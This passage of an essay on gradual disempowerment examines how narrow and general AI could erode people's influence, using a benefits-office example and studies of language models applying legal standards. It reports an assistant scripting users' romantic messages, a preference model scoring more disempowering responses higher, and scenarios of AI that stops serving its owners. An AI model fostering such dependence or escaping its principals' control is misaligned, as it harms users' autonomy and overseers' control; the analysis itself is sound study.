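Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster with little resistance, as both accounts describe. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People react to what they believe as well as to what is happening, so a wave of redundancies could start a movement against AI even if bad management caused the redundancies. He also expects the European Union, which has a stronger tradition of protecting workers, to take a different course from the United States or China.

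He overstates the omission a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the slide includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, though mainly to explain why a government with AI police might be able to prevent it. But he is right that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues explain how the opposition would form or why it would lose.

Jedlička's own examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Strikes have often achieved more, but they work by withholding labour that an employer needs. His objection is therefore strongest against forecasts about narrow AI, because employers would still need some workers. If AI could replace nearly everyone, protesters would have to rely on votes, sabotage or the sympathy of people in charge.

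### Power in a few hands

If most people became unnecessary, the people who owned the machines might still be in control. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this is much more likely than nobody being in control. Wages would disappear, but somebody would own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. A few countries and companies, perhaps dozens of people in all, would control the most advanced AI. If their systems were truthful and obedient, these people could find out that they were about to lose control and agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite AI that reliably serves its users is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not reliably serve its users.

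Davidson calls these rough notes, and the figure is a guess. It also depends on powerful people asking for unwelcome advice and acting on it. Presidents and chief executives already work under pressure from voters, shareholders and rivals, and a leader who slowed down because an AI adviser recommended it might lose the job to someone who didn't. In the same notes, Davidson works out a version of the story that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, people gradually adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control, because those who do so get ahead.

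Marta and Mr Hale would have no influence whether power ended up with machines or with thirty people. Narrow systems have already concentrated power on a much smaller scale, as when the Polish labour ministry used a points table to take decisions away from local job centres. But the ministry still answered to voters whose work and taxes the country needed.

### Giving the standard to a language model

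To see what general capability changes, suppose the managers of the benefits office replace the risk score with a large language model and leave everything else as it is. They instruct the model to excuse a late form if the claimant had good cause, and to ask whatever it needs to know. Mr Hale types that he had been in hospital but was home before the deadline. The model asks why he couldn't post the form. He mentions the stairs, and it asks whether anyone could have posted the form for him. It then either excuses him or asks for a letter from the ward.

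None of the narrow systems could have done this, because the script had no place for the stairs and the risk score didn't include them. The model can use a reason that nobody listed in advance because it has broad knowledge of operations, stairs and living alone, so its general capability is useful even though its job is narrow. Mr Hale might even prefer it to Marta on a day when she has 40 cases to close.

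But Marta kept her job under the risk score partly because someone had to have this conversation. Because the model can deal with Mr Hale, the office can do without her. The managers no longer have to keep her, though they still could, for example by having the model collect the facts and leaving the decision to her.

The caseworker's discretion would then pass to whoever writes the instructions. If that person adds a line saying that only medical letters count as evidence, every claimant in the country may face the new requirement that evening. Caseworkers would have taken months to apply it, and some would have quietly ignored it, which could have helped or harmed claimants.

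### How well language models apply rules and standards

The comparison assumes that language models can apply a standard sensibly, and there is some evidence that they can. Researchers have studied how people apply rules by asking them about a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while one with filthy bare feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. People give weight to both wording and purpose when they decide whether a visitor has broken the rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that put such cases to language models and found very high correlations between their answers and people's.

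Mr Hale's case resembles the new shoes. He fails the script's question about hospital, but the reason for excusing hospital patients also applies to him. A model that answers the shoe questions as people do might recognise this. But the researchers gave their subjects all the facts, while Marta has to find out what happened and decide whether to believe what she is told.

Legal standards often depend on what is reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models from six companies with 500 people on questions about reasonableness. The models' answers differed statistically from people's but often stayed within the range of human opinion. They also tended to favour governments and corporations, and were closer to the views of white, male, older and more educated participants. The study didn't test decisions about benefits, but if models also favoured the government there,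 claimants would be at a disadvantage, because the benefits office is part of the government.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that courts constantly appeal to what a reasonable person would think but rarely measure it, and that models are reliable enough to justify careful use in legal practice. A judge could compare her own view with a model's estimate of ordinary opinion and still decide the case herself, which would require much less trust in the model than letting it decide.

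"Good cause" is a legal standard that ordinary people may misread, so agreement with the public isn't quite the right test for Marta's replacement either. *JusticeAxis* (2026) scores models against three reference answers written by lawyers, and treats sound legal judgment as falling between rigid rule-following and discretion with no basis in law. Before using a model, an office could test it in a similar way on thousands of invented claims, which would be impractical with a caseworker, but the office would still have to decide whose answers counted as correct.

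### One model at every stage

A mistake in a language model can also affect more kinds of decisions than a mistake in a narrow system. The American hospital software affected only decisions about patients. An agency could use one language model to assess benefit claims, hear appeals and answer complaints, and the model's weaknesses might affect all three.

Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 valid claims, and all 10 claimants appeal. If the people on the appeal tribunal also wrongly reject one valid claim in ten, independently of the model's mistakes, they will uphold about one of the 10 refusals and correct the other nine. If the tribunal instead uses the same model with the same instructions and evidence, and gets the same answers, it will uphold all 10.

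Buying the tribunal's model from another company would help only if the two models made different mistakes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found the tendency to favour governments and corporations in a comparison of models from six developers, so changing supplier might not remove it. Nobody knows how often public bodies' language models make the same errors in practice. The closest real-world evidence is the hiring study, in which one supplier's software recommended rejecting some applicants everywhere they applied.

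### When people ask for the script

In the cases so far, an institution imposed the system on someone. People also hand their own decisions to general-purpose AI without being told to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

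The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Software rated each conversation so that no researcher had to read users' messages. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. The assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and users appeared to send the messages more or less as written. This is a script like Marta's, except that the users asked for it. Some users later regretted what they had sent, and one cluster of conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me".

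Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Most of these figures measure potential harm. Signs that someone had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, though people who regret following advice may not come back to say so.

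Users gave a thumbs-up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, and developers often use such ratings to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses people would prefer, with the aim of making assistants helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. General capability therefore doesn't prevent a proxy from missing the goal. Asking people what they want may not solve the problem either. Twitter's users said they didn't want the political posts its ranking gave them, but many of Claude's users seem to have been pleased at the time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may simply prefer to let someone else decide.

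A program that only wrote romantic messages could do some of the same damage. But a user can also ask a general assistant whether her brother is "toxic" and whether she should leave her job, without anyone having to design a separate product for each decision she hands over.

### Which losses need general capability

The answer depends on whose influence is at stake.

| What people could lose | Could single-task systems cause it? |
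|---|---|
| A caseworker's say over her cases | Yes, and so can a printed script |
| A claimant's chance to be heard | Yes, though a language model might restore it |
| A person's own judgement in private life | In one area at a time, as with a step counter |
| The bargaining power of one occupation | Yes |
| The bargaining power of nearly all workers | Only if many systems together covered most jobs |
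| Voters' influence over their government | To some extent |
| Everyone's influence, including that of leaders and owners | Probably not |

General capability can help the claimant, because a system that understands an unusual reason can respond to it. It becomes dangerous in the later rows of the table, where people have influence because they are hard to replace. The last loss would require capable systems, and it would also require leaders and owners to hand over control or their systems to stop serving them.

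Voters' influence is the hardest case to classify. Voters could lose some of it to narrow systems that never replace most workers. Face recognition and automatic fines, for example, would let a government watch and punish its opponents with far fewer police officers, and so with fewer people who might choose not to act. But the government would still depend on people who could refuse to repair the cameras or make the arrests.
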